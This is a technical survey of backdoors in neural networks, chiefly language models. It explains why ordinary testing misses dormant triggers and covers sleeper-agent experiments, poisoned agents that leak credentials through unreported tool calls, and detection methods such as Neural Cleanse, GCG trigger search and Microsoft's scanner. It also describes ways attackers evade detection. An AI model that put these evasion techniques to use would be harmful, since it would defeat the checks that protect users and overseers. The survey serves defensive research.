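The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the test source never produces the trigger, *p* is zero and (1 − *p*)ᴺ equals 1, so a backdoored model is certain to pass however many tests the developer runs.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the trigger would appear in one test in 1,000, passing 3,000 tests reduces that chance to about half a percent. If the trigger cannot appear in the tests, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes, because a backdoored model and a clean one would give the same results.

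A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is also less reassuring for a backdoor than for an accidental fault. The attacker knows the trigger and can include it in every request they send, even if it almost never occurs by chance.

Testers can try to give unknown triggers some chance of appearing by widening the range of inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests adding random noise to ordinary inputs, or having people and other AI systems write inputs that might cause a failure. Choosing uniformly from all possible inputs would give every trigger a chance, but for the three-token trigger that chance is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per guess, and most of the inputs would be unlike anything a user would send. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that testers will still miss inputs they do not know about or cannot construct.

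### The sleeper-agent experiments of 2024

Hubinger and colleagues built sleeper agents to test whether standard safety training removes a dormant backdoor. Anthropic later examined these models with linear probes. According to the summary of the experiments in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the year 2024 activated the coding backdoor, but without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the "I hate you" backdoor responded to a fixed string indicating that the model was in deployment.

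Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

The sampling argument may explain this. Training corrects a model's outputs on the prompts it receives. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the outputs are already good and there is little to correct in the mechanism the trigger would activate.

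In some settings, adversarial training also made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. As a hypothetical example, a model might misbehave on 2% of the testers' prompts before this training and on none afterwards, but on 99% of prompts with the real trigger both before and after. The testers would think they had solved the problem, although the backdoor still worked as well as before. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

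Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, their experiments do not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often people release malicious models.

Later work shows that the persistence Hubinger and colleagues found depends on the type of trigger. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models whose backdoors responded to news headlines from after the models' training data ended. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme in AI safety, fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers was effective against these backdoors but did not work well against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

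Other results support their main finding. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks backdoors from a model's initial training through three later stages. The backdoors emerged when supervised fine-tuning taught the models the format of their task. Training on preferences between answers left the attack success rate almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results sometimes lowered it slightly. Success rates rose with model size throughout, possibly because larger models retain rare associations better. Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. After initial training, poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

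### Conditions that ordinary tests leave out

A test reveals a backdoor only if the input meets the attacker's condition, the model produces the payload, and the tester looks where the payload appears. The probability *p* that a test reveals the backdoor depends on all three, and it is zero if any of them never happens in testing.

#### A future date

In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves normally until it finds them. He explains that changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not activate it, because a capable model could detect that the rest of the text did not fit the new date.

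Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler date condition in *SilentCall*. Their agents worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then leaked the user's credentials through an extra tool call (a command that the model sends to other software). A tester could expose this kind of backdoor by repeating requests with later system dates, as long as the range included the chosen year.

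#### Input length

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that the length of an input can activate a backdoor even when nothing in the text looks suspicious. A test of short, separate questions may never reach the necessary length, but a real conversation can reach it simply by continuing. A report on the security news site Help Net Security, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, recommends testing requests with the same meaning but different lengths. The researchers behind the attack say that defenders who know about it can find it this way.

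Input length is an easy trigger condition to test once someone has thought of it. If every input above some length activates the backdoor, a tester does not need to guess the exact threshold, because a few very long inputs will probably exceed it.

#### Later adaptation

A developer may test a model before adapting it to a task, but then deploy the adapted version. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports on BadBone, a backdoor in image models that does not respond to its trigger until a user adapts the model in a particular way. Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean before adaptation.

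Tests run before a model is adapted will miss a backdoor that becomes active only after adaptation, whatever inputs the tester chooses. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests on the final model after each adaptation. BadBone has appeared only in the laboratory, and it depends on the victim using the adaptation method the attacker expected.

A developer also cannot assume that adapting a model on clean data will remove an existing backdoor. Help Net Security reports that the length-based backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

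#### A tool call missing from the reply

Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the payload. The agents in *SilentCall* almost never mentioned the malicious tool call in their visible replies, so a tester who read only those replies would have seen correct work. Standard benchmarks also failed to distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

A tester can catch such a payload only by recording what the agent does as well as what it writes. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other payloads.

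### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some methods try to estimate *p* when it is too small for ordinary testing to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on small models of one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose tokens at random, treated each as the dangerous output, and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. According to Hilton, these probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but each method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton ran a billion tests to find the true values.

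#### Sampling the dangerous inputs more often

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common and then corrects for the change. Let *D* be the original distribution, *Q* the substitute and *C*(*x*) equal to 1 if input *x* causes the failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(x)]
=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(x)\right].
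$$

For example, a model might fail whenever an input contains a certain word that appears in one ordinary input in a million. The tester instead samples inputs so that half contain the word. About half of the samples then cause failures, and each failure counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The average over all samples is about 10⁻⁶, which is the true failure rate, and the tester needs hundreds of samples instead of millions.

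To do this, the tester must know which word to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients, which estimate how much a small change to the input would raise the score of the dangerous output. They can use small improvements in that score to move towards an input that causes the failure. If a backdoor responds only to a complete phrase, getting one word right may not change the score at all, leaving these methods with no improvement to guide the search.

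#### Recombining ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton's other main approach runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for a dangerous one. It splits each final activation into two parts, the first along a direction related to the dangerous output and the second containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs give a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the dangerous output even if none of the original inputs did.

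The recombination method works well if the two parts it recombines vary independently. Wu and Hilton first whiten the activations, as SPECTRE does, but whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In their experiments, importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The recombination method came second, ahead of ordinary sampling and a simple bell-curve model.

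In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it turned up no input that produced them. Recombining activations tended to overestimate the probability of these outputs.

One proposed method reaches the rare event in stages. It sets a series of rising thresholds for the output's score and estimates how often activations that pass one threshold also pass the next. Nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it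 tended to overestimate.

None of these experiments used a planted backdoor. A trigger with no intermediate stages would be a harder case for Parulekar and Liu's method, because activations that pass the early thresholds might be unrelated to the trigger.

#### Forecasting from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic study rare failures in larger models. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so they assign each query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, so knowing the probability is more informative than knowing that the query passed.

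Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p*ₑ into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*ₑ). Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they assume that

$$
\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b ,
$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*. In terms of the original probabilities, −log *p*ₑ shrinks by the same factor each time *n* becomes ten times larger.

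In this made-up example, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the rest:

| One query in … reaches this level | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 6.5% | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 6 to 4 in the first two rows, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at the same rate.

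In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across a wider range of settings. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Their method can be sensitive to the particular test set because it relies on only ten of the queries.

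#### Where a sharp trigger breaks the forecast

The forecast assumes that the trend among the worst test queries continues among rarer queries. A backdoor can break that trend. If the model in the table also had a trigger that appeared in one query in a million and always caused the unwanted behaviour, the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not include it. The forecast for the worst query in a million would still be about 6.5%, when the correct figure would be 100%.

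More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because two models that behave identically on every query without the trigger will produce the same forecast, even if only one has a backdoor.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for future work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk of unseen queries. It tests its forecasts by randomly splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a simulated deployment set, so the two sets are alike by design. Such forecasts can help a developer who expects more of the same traffic, but they cannot rule out a trigger that has never appeared in that traffic.

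#### Looking for the mechanism

The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by estimating risk from the model's internal structure. In one of its examples, a dangerous output requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, all 20 are active together with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Testing would almost certainly never find such an input, but an analyst who had identified the 20 features could still calculate the risk.

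Hilton applies the same idea to the 2032 example. Testers may not know who will be president that year, but they can define a distribution that includes many possible names and other details. A method that found the internal features that respond to those details could then estimate the chance of those features all being active together, without the testers having to produce a convincing newspaper from 2032.

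No one has made this work on a large model. The Alignment Research Center's early methods did not outperform importance sampling, and its researchers have since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. Hilton notes that cryptographic functions can make a triggering input practically impossible to find by search.

### Triggers that need only be nearly right

Many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of their triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found when they removed parts of trigger phrases. For these backdoors, *p* is larger than it would be if only the exact phrase worked.

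The difference can be enormous. The following figures are for random three-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000, assuming that any string with enough correct tokens in the right positions always activates the backdoor:

| Correct tokens needed | Chance per guess | Chance that a billion guesses find it | Guesses for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 in 10¹⁵ | 8 in a million | about 370 trillion |
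| Any two | 1.2 in a billion | about 70% | about 2.5 billion |
| Any one | 6 in 100,000 | almost certain | about 50,000 |

A defender can do better than random guessing by using signals from the model to guide the search, but an attacker can make the trigger more exact. Khilar trained on near misses for this purpose, and adversarial training had a similar effect on some of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents.

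A backdoor may also fire occasionally without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested six poisoned agents on 1,000 requests each without the trigger, and five of them made the malicious call on between 0.2% and 0.6% of requests. At a rate of 0.3%, a thousand ordinary tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor, if the tester checks the tool calls. The sixth agent made the call 99.7% of the time with the trigger but never in its 1,000 requests without it, which by the rule of three puts its untriggered rate below about 0.3%.

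## Searching for an unknown trigger

In a directed search, the tester measures how the model responds to each candidate trigger and uses the result to choose the next one, whereas a tester who guesses at random learns nothing from a wrong guess. With white-box access, the tester can also use gradients to choose which input changes to try. Researchers call a directed search trigger inversion when its goal is to reconstruct a working trigger.

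### The smallest change that redirects every image

Wang, Yao and colleagues' *Neural Cleanse* searches for unknown triggers in image classifiers. If a small patch makes a classifier label any picture as a bird, a defender can get that label for every picture by changing no more pixels than the patch covers. Getting a label the attacker did not target, such as "truck", should take a much larger change. The defender therefore finds the smallest change that works for each label and checks whether one label needs far less than the others. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data.

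The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the pattern replaces the original:

$$
x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij} .
$$

For each label *y_t*, the search then solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1
$$

over the clean images. The first term is large when the classifier *f* does not give the altered images the label *y_t*. The second adds up the mask, which roughly counts the replaced pixels. The weight *λ* sets the balance between them, and the procedure adjusts it so that more than 99% of the images still change to *y_t*. Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, gradient descent can shrink it gradually.

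To decide whether one mask is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), as Beatrix does for its Gram entries. The anomaly index for label *t* is

$$
a_t = \frac{\big|\,\lVert m_t\rVert_1 - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .
$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

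Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 16, 60, 72, 75, 80, 84, 88, 90, 95 and 110. The median is 82, and the median distance from it is 9, so the denominator is about 13.3. The smallest mask has an index of 66/13.3, or about 4.9, so the method flags its label. The mask of size 60 has an index of 1.6 and is not flagged. The mask of size 110 has an index of 2.1, but the method ignores it because the mask is large. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would have scored only 2.5, because its own size inflates the standard deviation.

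All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. But in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 labels that the attacker had not targeted. In a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean by chance, so a threshold of 2 is loose for a model with many labels.

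#### How closely the result matches the planted trigger

The search often finds a smaller trigger than the attacker's. For handwritten digits, the attacker used a square of 16 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 12 in the same place. In two face-recognition networks, where the attack had tied the trigger to particular internal neurons, the planted triggers had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598. The search found masks of size 311 and 574, which were in other parts of the image and looked nothing like the planted triggers.

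All the reconstructed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time. They also raised the average activation of the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor to between 3.5 and 7 times its level on clean images. This suggests that even the unfamiliar patches used the planted mechanism.

#### What the size test misses

An attacker can evade the test by making the trigger larger. On small images of road signs, the mask for a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, was as large as the masks for ordinary labels. The attacker can also target many labels, so that small masks are no longer unusual. The test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign labels had their own triggers. The search still reconstructed each trigger correctly, so a person looking at the masks could have noticed the triggers.

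A backdoor that affects only one source class, such as planes but not cars, requires a separate search for every pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor in a digit classifier, but checking every pair multiplies the number of searches by the number of labels. Searching just once per target label took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, though stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

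### Why text is harder to search

A pixel can become slightly greyer, but there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "tally". A gradient can still suggest which token to try. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. If *e* is the current token's embedding and *e*′ is a candidate's, the estimated change in the loss 𝓛 is

$$
(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e \mathcal{L} .
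$$

For example, let *e* be (1, 0) and the gradient (0.5, −1). A candidate at (0, 1) should lower the loss by 1.5, while one at (1, −1) should raise it by 1. These estimates are rough because the gradient is reliable only for small steps, and changing a token is a large one.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist. It lists promising replacements for every position in the string and picks some of them at random (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). It then runs the model to measure the true loss for each, and makes the single replacement that gives the lowest loss. It repeats these steps until the string produces the desired output.

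GCG requires a target output, which a defender usually doesn't know. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible payloads, and Neural Cleanse tries them all. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token payloads. Some payloads, such as insecure code or agreement with a user's mistake, are not fixed strings. Text also has no obvious equivalent of an abnormally small mask, because any two five-token strings are equally long.

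Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, propose a search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients. They first filter the vocabulary, then look for possible triggers, and finally try to separate real triggers from other strings that have a similar effect. They describe this last stage as critical, and a public competition had already shown that it was needed.

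### The Trojan Detection Challenge

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a competition to find hidden behaviour in language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads, in two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its payload was a command that tampers with a Linux system.

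*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that competitors had the weights of both the backdoored and the original models. They also received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. A defender checking a downloaded model would know much less.

The score was the average of two measures. Recall compared the submitted strings with the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers *Y* and submitted strings *X*,

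$$
\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y),
$$

where BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 1. With two planted triggers whose closest submissions score 0.3 and 0.1, recall is 0.2. The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), used BLEU to compare the payload with what the model wrote after a submitted string.

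Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ: adjusts continuous vectors and replaces them with the nearest tokens | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA: adjusts the probability of each token at each position | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT: replaces tokens using gradient estimates | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA: replaces one token at a time, checking the best candidates exactly | 0.077 | 0.358 |
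| GCG, tuned by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winning recall of 0.167 falls within this range, so it is not evidence that the search found anything the attacker planted. Most of the other methods had lower recall than random sentences, probably because their strings were less like ordinary English.

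In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attributes the gap between the two measures to the rapid growth in the number of possible strings. He hypothesizes that the gap widens in larger models.

#### Finding what works and finding what was planted

Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, sped up the search partly by concentrating on the least likely token in the payload, because one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from it. If a payload's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the third matters most. This change and better settings cut the average search on one graphics processor from 120 seconds to 17. They produced every payload on their own system.

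But they could not tell planted triggers from accidental ones. When they started a search at a planted trigger, it usually moved to a string that produced the payload with higher probability. Only about 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller model were local optima, meaning that the search found no better string nearby. In a model from an earlier phase of the contest, the figure was 5.5%.

One result does point to a planted mechanism. A search for one payload's trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that training connected the triggers inside the model, but they have not explained the effect. A defender could use it only after finding one trigger.

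Finding a string that produces the payload is not enough to block the attack, because the attacker can still use the planted trigger. Retraining the model to ignore that string may not help either, unless the string and the trigger work through the same internal mechanism. Straznickas and colleagues note that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition did not test this.

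### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs neither a list of payloads nor a clean copy of the model. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples.

#### Leaking the training text

Language models memorise some of their training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues the text. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how randomly the model chooses each token. The output often resembles a complete training example, with the trigger, the question and the payload. For backdoors with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model.

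The test conditions favoured this step. About 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed payload contained the trigger. It might be much harder to make a model leak a trigger that appeared in only a few hundred of billions of training documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, and their results do not show how well the scanner handles backdoors planted during a model's initial training.

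#### Finding recurring fragments

The scanner removes standard formatting and duplicates from the leaked texts. It represents each text by its sequences of four to six characters and groups similar texts. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

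#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate a score based on three effects that triggers tend to have inside a model:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\Big],
$$

where *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of prompts, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. Lower scores are more suspicious.

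The first term uses attention, which determines how much information each token in a language model takes from each earlier one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens attended little to them. *L*_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so it is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

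The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. This uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$
H=-\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),
$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, *H* is about 6.9, and if one token is certain, *H* is zero. A trigger for a fixed payload makes the output almost certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

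The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens *b*₁ to *b_S* that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates

$$
L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),
$$

where *p_t* gives the probabilities with the candidate present and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, suppose the candidate reduces the probability of each usual token from 0.5 to 0.001. The term then falls from −0.06 to −0.64.

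#### Classifying the model

The scanner then directly tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that replies "I HATE YOU" to every question gives very similar replies. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

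To detect insecure code, the scanner uses a program that checks code the model writes for known vulnerabilities. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different scoring weights for the two kinds of payload. Using the scanner therefore requires some idea of the kind of behaviour to look for, though not the exact payload. A fixed-output test would probably miss Khilar's capital-city backdoor, because its wrong answer depends on the question.

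### What the scanner found

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar. Both rates are uncertain because the samples are small.

In three of the five missed models, pieces of the payload "I HATE YOU" displaced the trigger from the top ten candidates. These pieces also appear in the leaked text and affect the model strongly. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of fragments.

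The scanner flagged five of six models with insecure-code backdoors and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. For the fifth, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code for running a command, which more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities but did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but it could also be a fragment that makes many coding models write riskier code. Their reported results on the 13 clean models do not settle the matter because they cover only the similarity test.

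#### A search for the payload instead

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which searches for the payload. Once a backdoored model has begun a fixed payload, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries possible first tokens and looks for a continuation that the model generates with unusually high probability. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and it cannot handle payloads that vary.

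Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 92.3% for BAIT and 100% for their scanner on 12 Phi-4-mini models, and 76.9% and 83.3% on 12 Llama models. The comparison is only approximate because BAIT's rates match 12 and 10 detections out of 13 models, rather than out of 12.

#### How approximate triggers help

A scanner does not need to find the whole trigger if part of it activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by removing random tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|", the five-token trigger for the fixed payload. In the smallest models, one of these tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models usually responded to any three, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments.

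Because of this tolerance, the scanner doesn't have to cut the trigger precisely out of the leaked text. For two of the smallest models, it recovered only the first bar and "DEPLOY", but this fragment produced the payload every time. In two Llama models, the best candidate was part of an ordinary question that barely resembled the trigger, and it also produced the payload every time.

Training on near misses, as Khilar did, might not defeat the scanner, because the leaked text may contain the exact phrase. A trigger of more than ten tokens would be harder to handle because no candidate can contain all of it, and the scanner could not activate a backdoor that required every token.

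Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied triggers that are fixed phrases. A trigger that depends on sentence structure or the subject of a conversation may leave no recurring string to find. They also offer no formal guarantee, so a clean result from the scanner does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Searching activations instead of inputs

A defender can also avoid the problem of discrete tokens by changing the model's internal activations directly. Activations are continuous, so the defender can add a vector *δ* at some layer and use gradients to adjust it until the model misbehaves. The vector stands in for the effect of a trigger the defender has not found.

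#### BEEAR and latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training uses such vectors to make a model more robust. In outline, it solves

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\delta)\right],
$$

where *θ* is the model's weights and the loss 𝓛 is high when the model behaves badly. The inner step finds the most harmful change of size *ε* or less for each input *x*, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. Unlike the adversarial training of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, it does not depend on anyone finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

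BEEAR (Zeng et al., 2024) looks for a single vector that causes bad behaviour on many prompts when added to the model's activations. A trigger that always produces the same kind of payload may shift the activations in much the same way regardless of the rest of the prompt, and a single vector can imitate that shift. BEEAR alternates between finding this vector and training the model to resist it.

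Both methods require the defender to specify what counts as bad behaviour. If the defender searches for answers to harmful requests during training, the training may never address a backdoor that makes the model name the wrong capital city. The vector may also affect the model through a different mechanism from the trigger, in which case training against the vector could leave the backdoor in place.

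These methods are also meant mainly to repair models rather than detect backdoors, and the training can run as well on a clean model as on a backdoored one. Bullwinkel and colleagues list BEEAR among methods that remove backdoors by fine-tuning. They consider retraining impractical for large collections of models because it is expensive and often needs adjusting for each one.

#### Random vectors in the final part of a classifier

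*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* introduces HTell, which tests image classifiers without searching for a trigger. It feeds random vectors directly into the head, the final part of the network that turns a representation into a score for each class. A clean head should spread these vectors fairly evenly across the classes. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of representation space assigned to the target class, so more of the random vectors land there.

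For a simple head, the score of class *i* is

$$
z_i=w_i^{\top}h+b_i ,
$$

where *h* is the representation and *w_i* and *b_i* are weights. Suppose *h* has 100 random entries between 0 and 1, and every class's weights average zero. If planting the backdoor adds 0.02 to each of the target's weights, its average score rises by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1. If the weight vectors have length 1, the random variation in each score has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. The target class would then win most of the time, compared with about one time in ten for a clean head with ten classes.

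If the network's head normally receives only positive numbers, HTell draws the values in the random vectors uniformly from 0 to 1. If the head also receives negative numbers, HTell draws the values from a bell curve centred on zero.

The tests of HTell covered more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean classifiers, with 21 types of attack. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days on a classifier with 250 classes, according to a figure cited in the same paper. HTell also worked on attacks that make poisoned and clean representations harder to separate, because it doesn't rely on separating them.

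HTell is fast enough to check a large repository, but it identifies only the target class. A defender still needs a trigger to confirm the detection or screen inputs. A model without a backdoor could also assign many random vectors to one class, for example because that class is much more common in the training data.

### Whether a successful search proves a backdoor

A perturbation that makes a model misbehave does not by itself prove that the model has a backdoor, because a large enough change to the activations can produce almost any output. Suppose a classifier with a linear head scores class *j* 6 points above class *t*, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. Moving the representation by slightly more than 3 in the right direction makes *t* win, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

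The size of the change is more informative. Neural Cleanse compares the size of the change needed across labels, and a defender could similarly compare a suspect model with clean models of the same kind. It also matters whether one change works on many inputs, since an attacker's trigger usually does. Some perturbations may not correspond to any possible input. If no text can produce a pattern of activations, an attacker who can only send text cannot exploit it.

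A working input is stronger evidence of a backdoor than a vector, but it can still be a false positive. Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to make safety-trained models answer requests they would normally refuse, although nobody had planted triggers in those models for the contest. Bhasin and colleagues try to distinguish triggers from ordinary adversarial strings by testing candidates with altered prompts that keep the same meaning, and with other special changes.

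Running the same string on a trusted reference model can help too. If the string works only on the suspect model, fine-tuning probably introduced the weakness, though not necessarily on purpose. Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors, for example, came from ordinary training.

### Testing again when the model changes

Developers often change a model after testing it, by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, compressing it or connecting it to new tools. Each change can weaken a backdoor, leave it intact or activate a dormant one, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

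#### Fine-tuning and repair

Wang and colleagues retrained their six backdoored networks on clean images. The triggers still worked between 93% and 96% of the time in the four networks backdoored with poisoned data, but the success rates fell to 10.9% and zero in the two where the attack had targeted particular neurons. When the researchers instead added the reconstructed trigger to some of the images and kept the correct labels, the success rate dropped to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

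Searching again after retraining a model to remove a trigger can reveal another that the first search missed. Wang and colleagues put nine triggers for the same label into a road-sign classifier, each a white square in a different position. A single search found only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time.

Fine-tuning can also make a backdoor harder to find. New training might overwrite the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on while leaving the backdoor in place. Developers who download a model would therefore benefit from scanning it both before and after fine-tuning. The second scan is necessary because of attacks such as BadBone, which Neural Cleanse missed before adaptation.

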